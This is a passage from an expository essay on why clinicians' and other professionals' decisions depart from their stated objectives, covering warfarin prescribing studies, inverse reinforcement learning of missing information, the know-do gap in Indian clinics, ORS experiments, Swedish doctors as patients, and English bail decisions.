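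On those figures, a physician with a weight of 1 should treat even the patient at the 10th percentile, because 3 is more than 1.8. Withholding the drug from the patient at the 90th percentile implies a weight of at least 6 / 1.8, or about 3.3. But a high weight alone can't explain what the physicians did. A physician who gave bleeds a high weight would still give the drug first to the patients with the most to gain. The physicians treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the preventable strokes, about as many as if they had chosen patients at random. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14% more strokes, and using all the predicted variation in benefit would have prevented 22% more.

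Abaluck and colleagues then looked for information that might justify the physicians' choices. They added records of conditions such as dizziness, fractures, past bleeds, liver disease and alcohol abuse, but these explained very little of the variation in treatment. They also checked whether the kinds of patients physicians tended to treat had benefited more in the trials than the model predicted, and found no sign that they had. Even when they reallocated the drug only among patients with a similar predicted risk of death, the best allocation prevented 19% more strokes than the physicians did.

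The researchers concluded that measurable differences in the drug's effects did not justify most departures. They acknowledged that their checks could not rule out a reason that appeared in neither the trials nor the hospital records. The checks also depended on the assumption that the drug caused the same number of bleeds in everyone.

### How uncertainty about bleeding reversed the reading

The same team dropped that assumption in slides from February 2025, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), which consider two scenarios. In one, the number of bleeds the drug causes is unrelated to the number of strokes it prevents. In the other, the number of bleeds the drug causes is proportional to the patient's bleeding risk without it, so a patient with three times the risk also suffers three times as much harm from treatment.

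Two invented patients show why this matters. The average harm is the same in both scenarios.

| Per 100 similar patients | Patient C | Patient D |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes the drug prevents | 3 | 5 |
| Bleeds without the drug | 3 | 9 |
| Extra bleeds if harm is unrelated to benefit | 2 | 2 |
| Extra bleeds if harm is proportional to bleeding risk | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a doctor treats patient C and not patient D. If harm is unrelated to benefit, treating C implies a weight of at most 1.5, and refusing D implies a weight of at least 2.5. No weight fits both decisions, so the doctor seems to have made a mistake. But if harm is proportional to bleeding risk, treating C implies a weight of at most 3, and refusing D implies a weight of at least 1.7, so any weight from 1.7 to 3 fits both decisions.

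As with patients C and D, the veterans with more to gain also tended to have a higher bleeding risk (a correlation of about 0.4). If harm is proportional to that risk, using a score based only on strokes tends to direct the drug to the people it is most likely to injure. The slides show that following the score could then be worse than choosing patients at random.

The team estimated how physicians responded to stroke benefit and bleeding risk, then simulated a population of physicians who responded the same way. They counted one way of choosing patients as better than another if it prevented more strokes for the same number of bleeds. Over 90% of the simulated physicians chose better than the score if harm was assumed to be proportional to bleeding risk, but none did if harm was assumed to be unrelated to benefit. Over 90% also did better than the score on a cautious "maxmin" criterion,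 which judges each way of choosing patients by its result under whichever assumption is worse for it.

The physicians' decisions were the same in both versions of the research. The interpretation changed because the team stopped assuming there were no differences in bleeding harm just because none had been detected. Across the trials, each extra bleed expected without the drug was associated with an estimated 0.296 extra bleeds caused by it (standard error 0.424, 95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 1.1). The trials are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a strong one between patients' underlying bleeding risk and the harm from the drug. The trial participants also had a lower average chance of bleeding than the veterans (2.7% compared with 5.0%).

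An analysis of individual trial patients gives some support to the idea that harm rises with risk. Among patients who received the drug, those with a higher predicted bleeding risk bled more. But the prediction did not work for patients who didn't receive the drug, so it is unclear what it was measuring. The slides describe the patient-level results as mixed.

Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025) studied cancer drugs in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, comparing patients at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted risk. Starting treatment increased serious adverse events 2.5 times as much in the high-risk patients, who were also four times less likely to enrol in trials. This makes proportional harm more plausible for warfarin but doesn't establish it, because blood thinners cause a different kind of harm.

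Beating the score is also a low standard if the score can do worse than chance. Physicians might also beat it for a bad reason. The 2022 paper cites a survey in which physicians overestimated the rate of warfarin-induced brain haemorrhages more than tenfold. A physician who avoided high-risk patients because of that error would appear to decide well in the scenario where high-risk patients suffer more harm.

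Chan reports in an abstract of the revised research that ranking patients by how likely physicians as a group were to treat them works better than strictly following the known guidelines. Pooling physicians' decisions removes many individual quirks, so this result is compatible with physicians collectively noticing something important while many of them apply it badly. When an individual physician cites the score but departs from it, the evidence on bleeding is too weak to show whether the departure was a mistake.

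### Measuring how much information would have to be missing

Abaluck and colleagues could identify the uncertain quantity, but in many data sets the analyst doesn't know what is missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much missing information it would take to make clinicians' decisions look right.

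In their example, treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is better for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but the data set omits blood pressure. An ordinary model would rate B as the better treatment and count a quarter of the decisions as wrong. But the same records would also fit if every decision was right and the model lacked a relevant fact.

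Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change that would make the decisions appear optimal. This resembles the calculation that one extra bleed per 100 patients would explain the refusal of patient A, but that calculation started from the doctor's stated weight. Benac and colleagues instead use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the objective from the records.

The method has two phases:

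1. Fit a single reward function to all the patients, using only the recorded information.
2. Freeze that reward. Then add adjustments for each patient's stay that make some treatments more or less attractive in particular conditions, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small.

Freezing the reward ensures that the adjustments explain only what the recorded information could not. In symbols, the reward for giving treatment *a* to patient *n* in condition *x* is

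*r*ₙ(*x*, *a*) = *r*₀(*x*, *a*) + Σ κₖ(*x*) *z*ₙₖₐ

Here *r*₀ is the shared reward from the first phase. Each κₖ marks a region of similar conditions, with a value near 1 at its centre that falls towards 0 further away. The number *z*ₙₖₐ is the adjustment for patient *n*, region *k* and treatment *a*. The measure of potentially missing information is the sum of the absolute values of each patient's adjustments, averaged over all patients.

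This measure needs a fixed scale. If the model could multiply the adjustments by any number, a large enough multiplier would allow arbitrarily small adjustments without changing any predicted decision. Benac and colleagues prevent this by fixing how the adjustments enter the reward. They also keep the noise level in the choice rule constant, because changing it would change the size of the adjustments needed.

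They first tested the method on simulated journeys in which they had hidden information on purpose. The average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one of the traveller's turns, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent facts determined one turn each. The measure therefore rose with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

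They then applied it to the treatment of low blood pressure in 1,684 intensive-care stays at the same Boston hospital as the earlier studies. Each hour, clinicians gave a vasopressor, fluids, both or neither. The researchers gave the model different amounts of the recorded data:

| Information given to the model | Decisions matched before adjustments | Decisions matched after adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
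|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and measurements that predict little | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All 14 clinical measurements and time | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

Adding measurements that predicted little hardly changed the size of the adjustments, while adding all the measurements reduced it by more than half. We would expect this if the adjustments were making up for missing useful information. The remaining 5.6 could reflect things that clinicians saw at the bedside but the database omits.

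The disagreement could also reflect clinicians' mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume that clinicians' decisions are close to optimal, so their method attributes any remaining disagreement to missing information and can't identify mistakes. If a quarter of the doctors' choices in the blood pressure example had been careless, the records could have been identical, and the method would then have given the same answer.

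The increase from 63% to 89% is not evidence of good decisions either. With 30 regions and four treatments, the model has up to 120 adjustments for each stay, and the average stay has only about 59 recorded steps. The penalty pushes many of the adjustments towards zero, but a model this flexible could fit many arbitrary decisions too.

The method is more useful for deciding whether to collect better data. A hospital could ask clinicians to record frailty for several months, then run the model with and without it. If including frailty made the adjustments much smaller, that would suggest clinicians had been responding to frailty or something closely related to it. It would not show that they gave frailty the right weight.

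### Skill that looks like preference

Doctors who make different decisions about similar patients may differ in diagnostic skill as well as in priorities. Analysts often attribute the different decisions to priorities, and *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) points out that standard methods assume this. The study examined radiologists looking for pneumonia and allowed both preferences and skill to vary. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), it used more than 4 million potential cases and found that skill helps explain why patients with the same condition receive different diagnoses.

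An invented example shows how the two get confused. Two radiologists read the X-rays of the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Both think missing a case is four times as bad as diagnosing pneumonia in someone who doesn't have it, so both diagnose it whenever its probability is at least 20%.

| | More skilled radiologist | Less skilled radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that look suspicious | 100, including 80 with pneumonia | 250, including 75 with pneumonia |
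| X-rays that look clear | 900, including 20 with pneumonia | 750, including 25 with pneumonia |
| Patients diagnosed | 100 | 250 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 25 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses two and a half times as many patients, although both radiologists have the same objectives. For the less skilled one, a suspicious X-ray means a 30% chance of pneumonia, which is high enough to justify a diagnosis. If a missed case were only as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 50% and this radiologist would diagnose nobody.

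An analyst who assumed that both radiologists had the skill of the first would infer that the second had diagnosed pneumonia in at least 150 people whose X-rays looked clear, each with only about a 2% chance of having it. Those diagnoses would make sense only if the radiologist thought a missed case was at least 44 times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist who truthfully stated a weight of 4 would therefore appear to have a revealed weight of 44 or more.

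A difference in preference alone can't explain why the second radiologist diagnosed pneumonia more often and also missed more cases. A radiologist who was equally skilled but more worried about missing pneumonia would have missed fewer.

Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* suggests that the real radiologists similarly regard a missed diagnosis as worse than treating a healthy patient, which leads the less skilled to diagnose more people.

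This comparison works only if the radiologists see similar patients. Chan and colleagues relied on settings where patients are assigned almost at random, but assignment in emergency departments can be far from random. In *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, Chang and Obermeyer (2020) examined 294,915 visits and found that physicians differed in which patients they chose to see. Adjusting for this substantially changed how physicians ranked by intensity of treatment. An apparent preference for intensive treatment may therefore partly reflect a tendency to choose sicker patients.

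Chan and colleagues say that even with random assignment, the data may only partially identify skill and preference, narrowing each to a range. If the clinician's stated weight falls inside the range for preference, an analyst should not report a mismatch.

Another sign of skill is how strongly a doctor responds to relevant facts about the patient. Currie and Macleod (2018) distinguish skill at diagnosis from skill at procedures, and find that doctors whose decisions are more sensitive to a patient's condition achieve better outcomes. A small regression weight on an important cue could therefore mean that the doctor is poor at recognising what the cue implies. For the invented doctor, the analyst could ask a specialist to reread the heart tracings without seeing the prescriptions, and set aside any refusals where the doctor had missed the irregular rhythm.

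### Options that were not available

The last check concerns what the doctor could actually choose. So far, the analyst has assumed that patient A would receive either the blood thinner or nothing. But the 2006 and 2008 guidelines also allowed aspirin for patients with low stroke-risk scores. Suppose patient A took aspirin, which in this invented case would prevent 1.5 strokes and cause 0.5 bleeds per 100 patients. The doctor then preferred aspirin to the blood thinner if

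1.5 − 0.5*w* ≥ 3 − 2*w*

which means that *w* is at least 1. The stated weight of 1 now fits, and the apparent mismatch came from leaving out an option.

An analyst can make the opposite mistake by including an option that the doctor didn't have. Newer blood thinners may cause fewer bleeds, but they weren't sold in the United States until 2010, and fewer than 2% of the veterans received one. Judging a doctor who withheld warfarin in 2005 as if they had turned down one of these drugs would be unfair. A doctor might also withhold warfarin from patients who seem unlikely to attend the regular blood tests. Abaluck and colleagues tested this possibility in the 2022 version by predicting which patients would fill their prescriptions and stay within the safe dosing range. Including those predictions changed their estimates of how physicians responded to the score very little.

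Patients can refuse treatment too. In a 1994 study that the paper cites, 93% of patients with atrial fibrillation who were offered warfarin accepted it. If the veterans accepted it at a similar rate, refusals would account for only a small part of the half who went untreated. But a missing prescription doesn't show whether the doctor offered the drug, so the analyst would need to check the notes for an offer before treating any one case as the doctor's choice.

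## Finding out why clinicians depart from their stated objectives

After establishing that a mismatch is real, an analyst needs to find its cause, because different causes need different remedies. Suppose a doctor says that oral rehydration salts (ORS) are the right treatment for a child with diarrhoea, then sells the parents an antibiotic instead. The doctor may think the parents want the antibiotic, may earn more from it, or may have run out of ORS, and an analyst could not tell which from the sales record alone.

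To tell the possible causes apart, researchers change one and keep the others the same, or look for situations where this has happened by chance. The table lists nine causes, with a pattern each would produce and a test that could help identify it.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses about what patients want | Care changes when patients say what they want | Send actors who ask for different treatments, chosen at random |
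| Payment | Clinicians favour the option that pays more | Remove the profit from the choice and change nothing else |
| Shortages | Care is worse when supplies run out | Give free stock to randomly chosen clinics |
| Time pressure | Care is worse at busy times | Compare the same clinician's decisions about similar patients at busy and quiet times |
| Fear of blame | Clinicians do more wherever an omission could bring a complaint | Compare decisions before and after a change in liability law |
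| Habit | The usual choice continues after the reason for it has gone | Change the pre-selected option on the order form |
| Errors of judgement | Some patients get too much care while others who need it more get too little | Compare decisions with what later happened to the patients |
| Lack of self-knowledge | Clinicians sincerely misdescribe their own decisions | Pay clinicians to predict their own decisions accurately |
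| Statements shaped to please | Answers depend on who is asking | Vary at random who asks and whether the answers are anonymous |

Poor self-knowledge or a wish to please can lead clinicians to misstate their aims without changing how they treat patients, so a clinician who departs from a stated objective may still be treating patients exactly as intended.

### The know-do gap

Much of the evidence comes from research on the *know-do gap*, the difference between the care a clinician knows to be right and the care they give. Researchers usually measure knowledge with a vignette. To measure practice, they can send an actor to the clinic with the same complaint, without telling the clinician which visitor is the actor. Every clinician faces the same case, and the researchers know what the actor said. Watching real consultations is less reliable, because clinicians may behave differently when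 they know they are being watched.

Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, used vignettes and visits by actors to study 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no formal medical degree. In the diarrhoea vignette, a father wanted help for a two-year-old with two days of loose stools. Actors took a similar case to 178 of the practitioners. In the vignette, 72.4% said they would give oral rehydration salts (ORS), but only 17.4% gave them to the actors. The share who offered potentially harmful drugs without ORS was 20.9% in the vignette and 71.9% with the actors.

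Even in the vignette, most practitioners who chose ORS added antibiotics or other unnecessary drugs, and only 3.5% described fully correct treatment. The know-do gap for pneumonia was small, but only 8.8% chose the correct drugs in the vignette and 13.0% did so with the actors. A small gap can therefore mean that clinicians are acting on poor knowledge.

Hammer, Das and Mohpal (2016), in *The “Know-Do” gap in primary medical care*, compared vignettes and visits case by case in Madhya Pradesh, India, for asthma, unstable angina (a warning sign of a heart attack) and childhood diarrhoea. The actors visited before the vignette interviews, so the interviews could not have influenced the treatment. This table shows the 366 comparisons for doctors with an MBBS, the standard Indian medical degree.

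| Treatment described in the vignette | Actor got correct treatment | Actor got too much treatment | Actor got incorrect treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 46 | 44 | 115 |
| Too much | 42 | 114 | 81 | 237 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

When doctors described correct treatment in the vignette, they gave it to the actor in 22% of cases, compared with 18% when they described too much treatment. A correct answer therefore predicted correct care only slightly better than an excessive one did. Measurement error may partly explain why the difference was so small, since one answer about one imaginary patient is an imprecise measure of what a doctor knows.

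Hammer and colleagues report little difference between public and private doctors in how often they described correct treatment but gave too much. These 46 cases are the ones that might suggest deliberate profiteering, but if profit were the main reason, we would expect private doctors to overtreat in this way more often.

### Three causes tested in 253 towns

Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, tested three explanations in one experiment. They studied more than 2,000 private providers, including clinics and pharmacies, in 253 towns in Bihar and Karnataka. Diarrhoea kills nearly 500,000 children a year worldwide, and oral rehydration salts (ORS) could prevent almost all of these deaths. According to *Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care* (2024), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research,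 86% of the providers said beforehand that they would give ORS to a child with diarrhoea.

The researchers trained 25 actors to pose as fathers of two-year-olds with diarrhoea. Each provider received one visit, with one of four scripts chosen at random:

- The father asks for ORS.
- The father asks for an antibiotic.
- The father has no preference and will buy what the provider recommends.
- The father has no preference and will buy the medicine elsewhere.

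The trial's registration, *What Drives Poor Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2021), explains how the fourth script removed the profit motive. The father says he can get free medicine from an uncle who owns a drug shop, but wants a professional's advice because the uncle knows little about treatment. The provider then earns nothing from recommending a more expensive drug, but still receives any consultation fee.

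To test the effect of shortages, the researchers gave a six-week supply of ORS to all the providers in half of the towns. They randomised whole towns so that providers with free stock couldn't pass it to neighbours in the comparison group. In every visit, they counted a written recommendation to get ORS from a pharmacy as well as ORS given on the spot, so a provider with none in stock could still be counted as recommending it.

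| Change | Average effect on giving or prescribing ORS | Effect in particular places | Estimated share of underprescribing explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father asks for ORS rather than stating no preference | Up 27 percentage points, from 28% to 55% | — | 42% |
| Provider receives free stock | Up 7 points | Up 17 points at clinics that sell medicine | 6% |
| Provider has no sale to gain from | No effect | Up 9 points at pharmacies | 5% |

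The 27-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The registration lists 572 visits by fathers who asked for ORS and 560 by those who stated no preference and would buy on the spot. With samples this size, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. The test of the profit motive has a similar margin, so a small average effect of profit could have gone undetected.

The last column of the table depends on how common each barrier is as well as how large its effect is when present. Suppose 40% of children miss out on a treatment. Drug shortages reduce treatment by 30 percentage points where they occur, but only one clinic in ten has them, so they account for 3 of the 40 missing points, or 7.5%. A mistaken belief reduces treatment by only 15 points, but eight clinicians in ten hold it, so it accounts for 12 of the 40 points, or 30%.

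Wagner and colleagues made their own estimates by combining the experimental effects with surveys of providers and households. On average, providers thought only 18% of their patients wanted ORS. But households said they preferred ORS more often than any other treatment, and according to NIH, about half of parents prefer it.

### Why pharmacies and clinics differed

The researchers report that removing the profit motive increased ORS prescribing only at pharmacies. Antibiotics bring in nearly twice as much profit as ORS. Profit on medicine could have affected pharmacies more because they depend on what they sell, whereas clinics may also charge for consultations. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

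The effect of free stock also fits how providers work. A clinic that sells medicine loses a sale if it recommends something it doesn't have, so it may recommend what it has in stock instead. A clinic that only writes prescriptions has no such incentive. The effect at clinics that sell medicine is therefore larger than the 7-point average.

Shortages also explain only part of why patients at public facilities in the Indian state of Odisha often buy medicine privately that they could get free. According to *Public patient forwarding to private pharmacies*, more than 70% of public patients who had a prescription bought private drugs. Hospitals with better stocks had fewer such patients, but stock levels made no difference in primary care. Even at facilities with more than 75% of drugs in stock, at least 60% of patients got drugs from the private sector. These are comparisons between facilities,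 so other differences between them may have affected the results.

### What the experiment left unexplained

The three estimated shares add up to 53%, which leaves almost half of the underprescribing unexplained. Even when a father asked for ORS, 45% of providers neither gave nor prescribed it, and a mistaken belief that he did not want it can't explain those cases.

The experiment also does not show how much providers would change if they learned what parents generally want. The researchers randomised the father's request, not the provider's belief about other patients. A provider who learns that half of parents want ORS will still be unsure what the next parent wants, so this information might have less effect than a direct request. A request may also work in other ways, for example by suggesting that the father knows about the treatment and would notice if he got something worse. Wagner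 and colleagues suggest informing providers and encouraging parents to ask for ORS. Testing the two separately would show how much of the effect comes from correcting providers' beliefs about what parents generally want.

What parents "want" is also ambiguous. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, found that caregivers in India and Kenya generally thought well of ORS. But when asked which medicine for diarrhoea was strongest, 62% of caregivers in India ranked antibiotics first and 23% ranked ORS first. A provider who says that 18% of patients want ORS may be thinking of what parents consider powerful, while the household survey asked what they prefer. The surveys covered different people, so the similarity between 18% and 23% may be a coincidence. Asking providers and parents the same question would help settle this.

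A provider's mistaken belief about what parents want affects treatment only if the provider also cares about satisfying them. The provider may be trying to respect their wishes or to keep them as customers. Under the script about the uncle's shop, the provider couldn't profit from that one sale but could still hope the family would come back. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which aim made the father's request so effective.

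Habit might explain some of the remaining cases. In the earlier Bihar study, visits for diarrhoea lasted only 1.6 minutes on average. Practitioners asked fewer than three of the 12 essential questions, and 92.7% offered treatment without seeing the child. This looks like habit, but a clinician who considers the case simple might behave the same way. Researchers could test this by changing the routine, for instance by putting a packet of ORS on top of the order pad in randomly chosen clinics. If ORS prescribing rose among providers who already had plenty of it and knew its benefits, habit or inattention would be a plausible cause.

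### Payment, time pressure and trust

Payment can improve care as well as distort it. Researchers in Delhi tested doctors with vignettes, then observed them at work a month later. Private doctors, who earned a fee for each visit, came closer to practicing what they had shown they knew in the vignettes than public doctors on fixed salaries. In a separate Indian study that used actors posing as patients, Das and Holla found that higher prices in the private sector were associated with more effort and more correct treatment, but also with more unnecessary treatment. In the public sector, salary was unrelated to any measure of quality. Fees may reward both careful diagnosis and the sale of drugs the patient doesn't need.

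*The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) pools more than 5,000 visits by actors posing as patients in India, China and Kenya. The gap between what providers knew and what they did was larger among those who knew more. This is partly arithmetic, because a provider who doesn't know the right treatment can't fall short of that knowledge. But it also means more training would not necessarily close the gap.

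Time pressure is an unlikely explanation in these clinics. In the two groups that researchers observed for a whole day, providers spent four to eight hours at the clinic but less than one hour seeing patients. Banerjee and colleagues also cite several studies in which a heavier patient load did not reduce the quality of care. This evidence comes from settings with a lot of spare capacity, so we can infer little from it about a crowded emergency department.

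Effort also seems to have paid well enough to be worthwhile. Providers who spent longer and asked more of the necessary questions charged more. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that a provider would have to value their time at $94 a day for the extra effort not to pay, while men with secondary schooling in comparable cities earned about $7.30 a day. Individual providers also charged more to the patients on whom they spent more effort, so the link between effort and price didn't arise only because better providers charge more.

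One proposed explanation is that patients' lack of trust leads doctors to hold back. A gynaecologist in the Indian city of Patna told a researcher that patients would leave and not return if told immediately that they needed expensive tests. The doctor instead gave them some medicine, asked them to come back in three days and introduced the tests gradually. On this account, a doctor may know the right care and want to provide it, but expect the patient to reject it. This resembles the wrong guesses about ORS, except that the doctor's expectation may be correct.

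A training programme in West Bengal provides some support. Researchers offered places at random to health workers without formal qualifications. The programme had little or no effect on their medical knowledge, but they treated more cases correctly. Their patients' unnecessary spending fell by 19%, while the health workers' revenue rose by 9%. Banerjee and colleagues think that the well-publicised training made patients trust these health workers more, and so willing to pay for more careful treatment.

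But the training could also have made providers feel more responsible or more closely watched. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly vary whether patients learn that a provider has taken the course. If trust is the main reason for the improvement, telling patients should make a large difference even among providers with the same training.

### Fear of blame or an error of judgement

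Many of the doctors in Cutler and colleagues' survey admitted intervening because they feared malpractice claims. This fear should make a doctor do more wherever an omission might lead to a complaint, whereas an error of judgement can make the same doctor do too much for some patients and too little for others.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan apply this distinction to testing for blocked heart arteries, which can cause a heart attack. They note that up to 90% of these tests in emergency departments are wasted, yet missed heart attacks remain a leading reason for malpractice claims. They propose using a computer model to identify patients at predictably low risk, testing fewer of them, and using some of the saved tests for high-risk patients whom doctors currently leave untested.

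Suppose a doctor tests a patient whose chance of a blocked artery is 1%, but doesn't test another whose chance is 10%. This pattern suggests an error. If the doctor fears missing a heart attack enough to test at a 1% risk, the same fear should justify a test at 10%. Payment for each test doesn't easily explain the decisions either, because testing both patients would bring in more money. The doctor may have focused on the first patient's chest pain and overlooked a less obvious combination of signs in the second.

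But the second patient might be too frail for the treatment that would follow a positive test, and the model, like the stroke score in the atrial fibrillation research, might not account for this. Following untested patients would show whether those with a high predicted risk had more heart attacks, but not whether testing would have helped them. The analyst can't learn whether testing helps without variation in testing that is unrelated to the patients, such as when similar patients arrive while different doctors happen to be on duty.

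A doctor might order too many tests for fear of being sued and also give them to the wrong patients because of poor judgement. If a change in liability law reduced the number of tests without improving the choice of patients, that would suggest the two problems had separate causes.

### What doctors do when they are patients

The care doctors receive as patients offers another way to narrow down the causes. A doctor who is ill should understand the guidelines better than most patients and find them easier to discuss. If ignorance or poor communication were the main reason people ignore guidelines, doctors and their families should follow them more often than other people do.

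Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, found that doctors and their close family in Sweden followed prescription drug guidelines less often than other patients. They examined 63 guidelines in data covering about 5.9 million people. Patients without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar patients who were doctors or had one as a partner, parent or child. The difference was 8.4 percentage points when the researchers counted only doctors themselves as having access to expertise.

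The researchers considered several explanations:

- Income and education do not seem to account for the difference, because adjusting for them made it slightly larger.
- Better health is also an unlikely explanation, since adjusting for five major conditions changed little.
- Doctors' families use more prescription drugs, but they were about equally likely to depart from guidelines that recommend a drug and from guidelines that advise against one. Being more comfortable with medicine can't explain both.

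Finkelstein and colleagues found more support for the idea that expertise gives people the confidence to ignore guidelines they don't think are in their interest. For drugs in pregnancy, the difference was smaller when the warning was stronger. The difference was largest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Antibiotic guidelines partly serve public health, for example by recommending that children with respiratory infections start with an antibiotic that targets fewer kinds of bacteria.

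A doctor could sincerely support that guideline for patients in general and still want the broader drug for their own child. Their stated objective would include protecting the public, but their decision would show that they give more weight to their child. This would be a real difference in priorities, so giving the doctor more information about the drugs might not remove it.

The Swedish data do not include what the doctors said about the guidelines, so they can't show that any individual doctor had this conflict. They also don't identify who wrote each prescription. A colleague may have treated the doctor and still worried about blame or about pleasing a fellow professional. The comparison is therefore better evidence against ignorance than against the other causes. It also doesn't show that the doctors were right to depart from the guidelines, because experts may be overconfident, as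 Finkelstein and colleagues note.

### Errors in what clinicians say about themselves

Clinicians are sometimes mistaken about what influences their decisions. The GPs who judged imaginary patients were often wrong about how much each fact had influenced them, and clinicians can be similarly wrong about where their beliefs come from.

In 1982, Avorn, Chen and Hartley compared what primary care doctors said influenced them with what they believed about two groups of drugs. Commercial and scientific sources gave different messages about both groups: propoxyphene, a painkiller, and cerebral vasodilators, which widen blood vessels in the brain. According to *Efficacy and Cost containment in Hospital and Pharmacotherapy*, the doctors said that advertisements and salespeople did not influence them heavily, but their beliefs about how well the drugs worked matched the commercial messages rather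 than the scientific ones.

The test was informative because advertisements and research disagreed about the chosen drugs. If they had agreed, the doctors' beliefs would have fitted either source. But a match with the advertisements does not prove that advertising caused the beliefs. Doctors might have reached the same view because patients said they felt better, or because colleagues recommended the drugs.

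Relias Media's *Does ‘Detailing’ Change Prescribing Behavior?* describes later research on 19 American academic medical centres that restricted visits and other activities by drug company representatives. The restrictions were associated with an 8.7% fall in the market share of the promoted drugs, or about 1.7 percentage points given their average share of 19.3%. The effect is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with many doctors' view that sales visits have little influence on them.

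These doctors may have described their objective accurately but misjudged the evidence. A doctor who wants to prescribe the most effective painkiller will prescribe an advertised drug if they believe the advertisement's claim that it works best.

It is harder to tell whether an inaccurate statement is an honest mistake or an attempt to please the questioner. Paying clinicians to predict their own decisions accurately could help, because those who had been exaggerating would have a reason to stop, while those who lacked self-knowledge would still be wrong. Researchers would need to use decisions already on file so that clinicians couldn't change their decisions to match their predictions.

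The Bihar vignettes show how the two explanations can lead to different predictions. After practitioners described their treatment, the interviewers asked whether it included antibiotics. For diarrhoea, where antibiotics were unnecessary, 12.6% falsely said it did not. For pneumonia, where antibiotics were the right treatment, only 1.1% did so.

If practitioners simply didn't know which drugs were antibiotics, we might expect similar error rates for both illnesses. The difference suggests that some of them knew antibiotics were wrong for diarrhoea and gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. But practitioners may have used different drugs for the two illnesses, and those for diarrhoea may have been harder to recognise as antibiotics. Researchers could check this by asking the same practitioners, in a separate interview, to sort the drugs they had named into antibiotics and other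 medicines.

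## The same comparison for judges and central bankers

Bail judges and central bankers, like clinicians, repeatedly make similar decisions under uncertainty and have to justify them. The law also gives them an objective, at least in outline. If their decisions depart from their stated aims in the same ways that clinicians' decisions do, the mismatches found in medicine probably don't come from anything peculiar to treating patients.

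### Magistrates deciding on bail in England

When an English court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates, most of them unpaid volunteers, decide whether to release the defendant unconditionally, set conditions such as living at a particular address, or order custody. Under the Bail Act 1976, the main reasons for refusing bail are the risks that the defendant will fail to return, commit another offence or interfere with witnesses. The Act requires magistrates to consider the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and community ties, and the strength of the evidence, but it does not specify how much weight to give each.

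Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, recorded 342 bail hearings in two courts, one provincial and one metropolitan, noting up to 25 cues in each. A rule with three questions fitted the provincial court's decisions best:

1. Did the prosecution ask for conditions or oppose bail?
2. Did the previous court impose conditions or custody?
3. Did the police impose conditions or custody?

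If the answer to any of these questions was yes, the rule predicted conditions or custody; otherwise it predicted unconditional release. The metropolitan court's rule used previous convictions for a similar offence first, then the police decision, then the previous court's decision.

Dhami compared these rules with a weighted sum of all the cues, which is closer to what the law seems to require. Dhami fitted each model to some of the hearings, used it to predict 60 others, and repeated this ten times with different hearings.

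| Decisions predicted correctly | Simple rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial court, hearings used for fitting | 95% | 89% |
| Provincial court, other hearings | 92% | 80% |
| Metropolitan court, hearings used for fitting | 96% | 82% |
| Metropolitan court, other hearings | about 86% | 73% |

About half the magistrates returned a questionnaire on what mattered in their decisions. They mostly named factors listed in the Act. None mentioned the police decision, which appeared in both courts' rules. In the provincial court, two mentioned the prosecution's request and two the previous court's decision. The mismatch was smaller in the metropolitan court, where nine magistrates named previous convictions.

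A magistrate who leaves a factor off a questionnaire is not necessarily denying its influence. A magistrate might also regard the prosecution's request as a summary of the facts rather than a separate consideration. If nothing has changed since the last hearing, repeating the previous court's decision may be sensible. In the metropolitan court, magistrates lacked information about similar convictions in 136 of 183 hearings and about the police decision in the same number, so the rule often amounted to repeating the previous court's decision.

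But deferring to earlier decisions is a good shortcut only if those decisions reflected the facts. In the journal article on these hearings, *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami reports that those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, and describes the courts as "passing the buck". With so much information missing, a moderate relationship might have gone undetected. The magistrates gave reasons in open court in only 20% of the provincial hearings and 13% of the metropolitan ones, and most of those reasons came from a printed form.

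Dhami also asked 81 magistrates to decide invented cases and then rank nine cues by importance. The correlation between a magistrate's own ranking and the ranking fitted to their decisions averaged 0.09, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. This average is not directly comparable with the Plymouth GPs' much higher 0.66, which is a different kind of correlation. The GPs also judged 130 cases, whereas Dhami fitted each magistrate's ranking to just 27. With so few cases, the fitted ranking could have been largely noise even for a magistrate with perfect self-knowledge.

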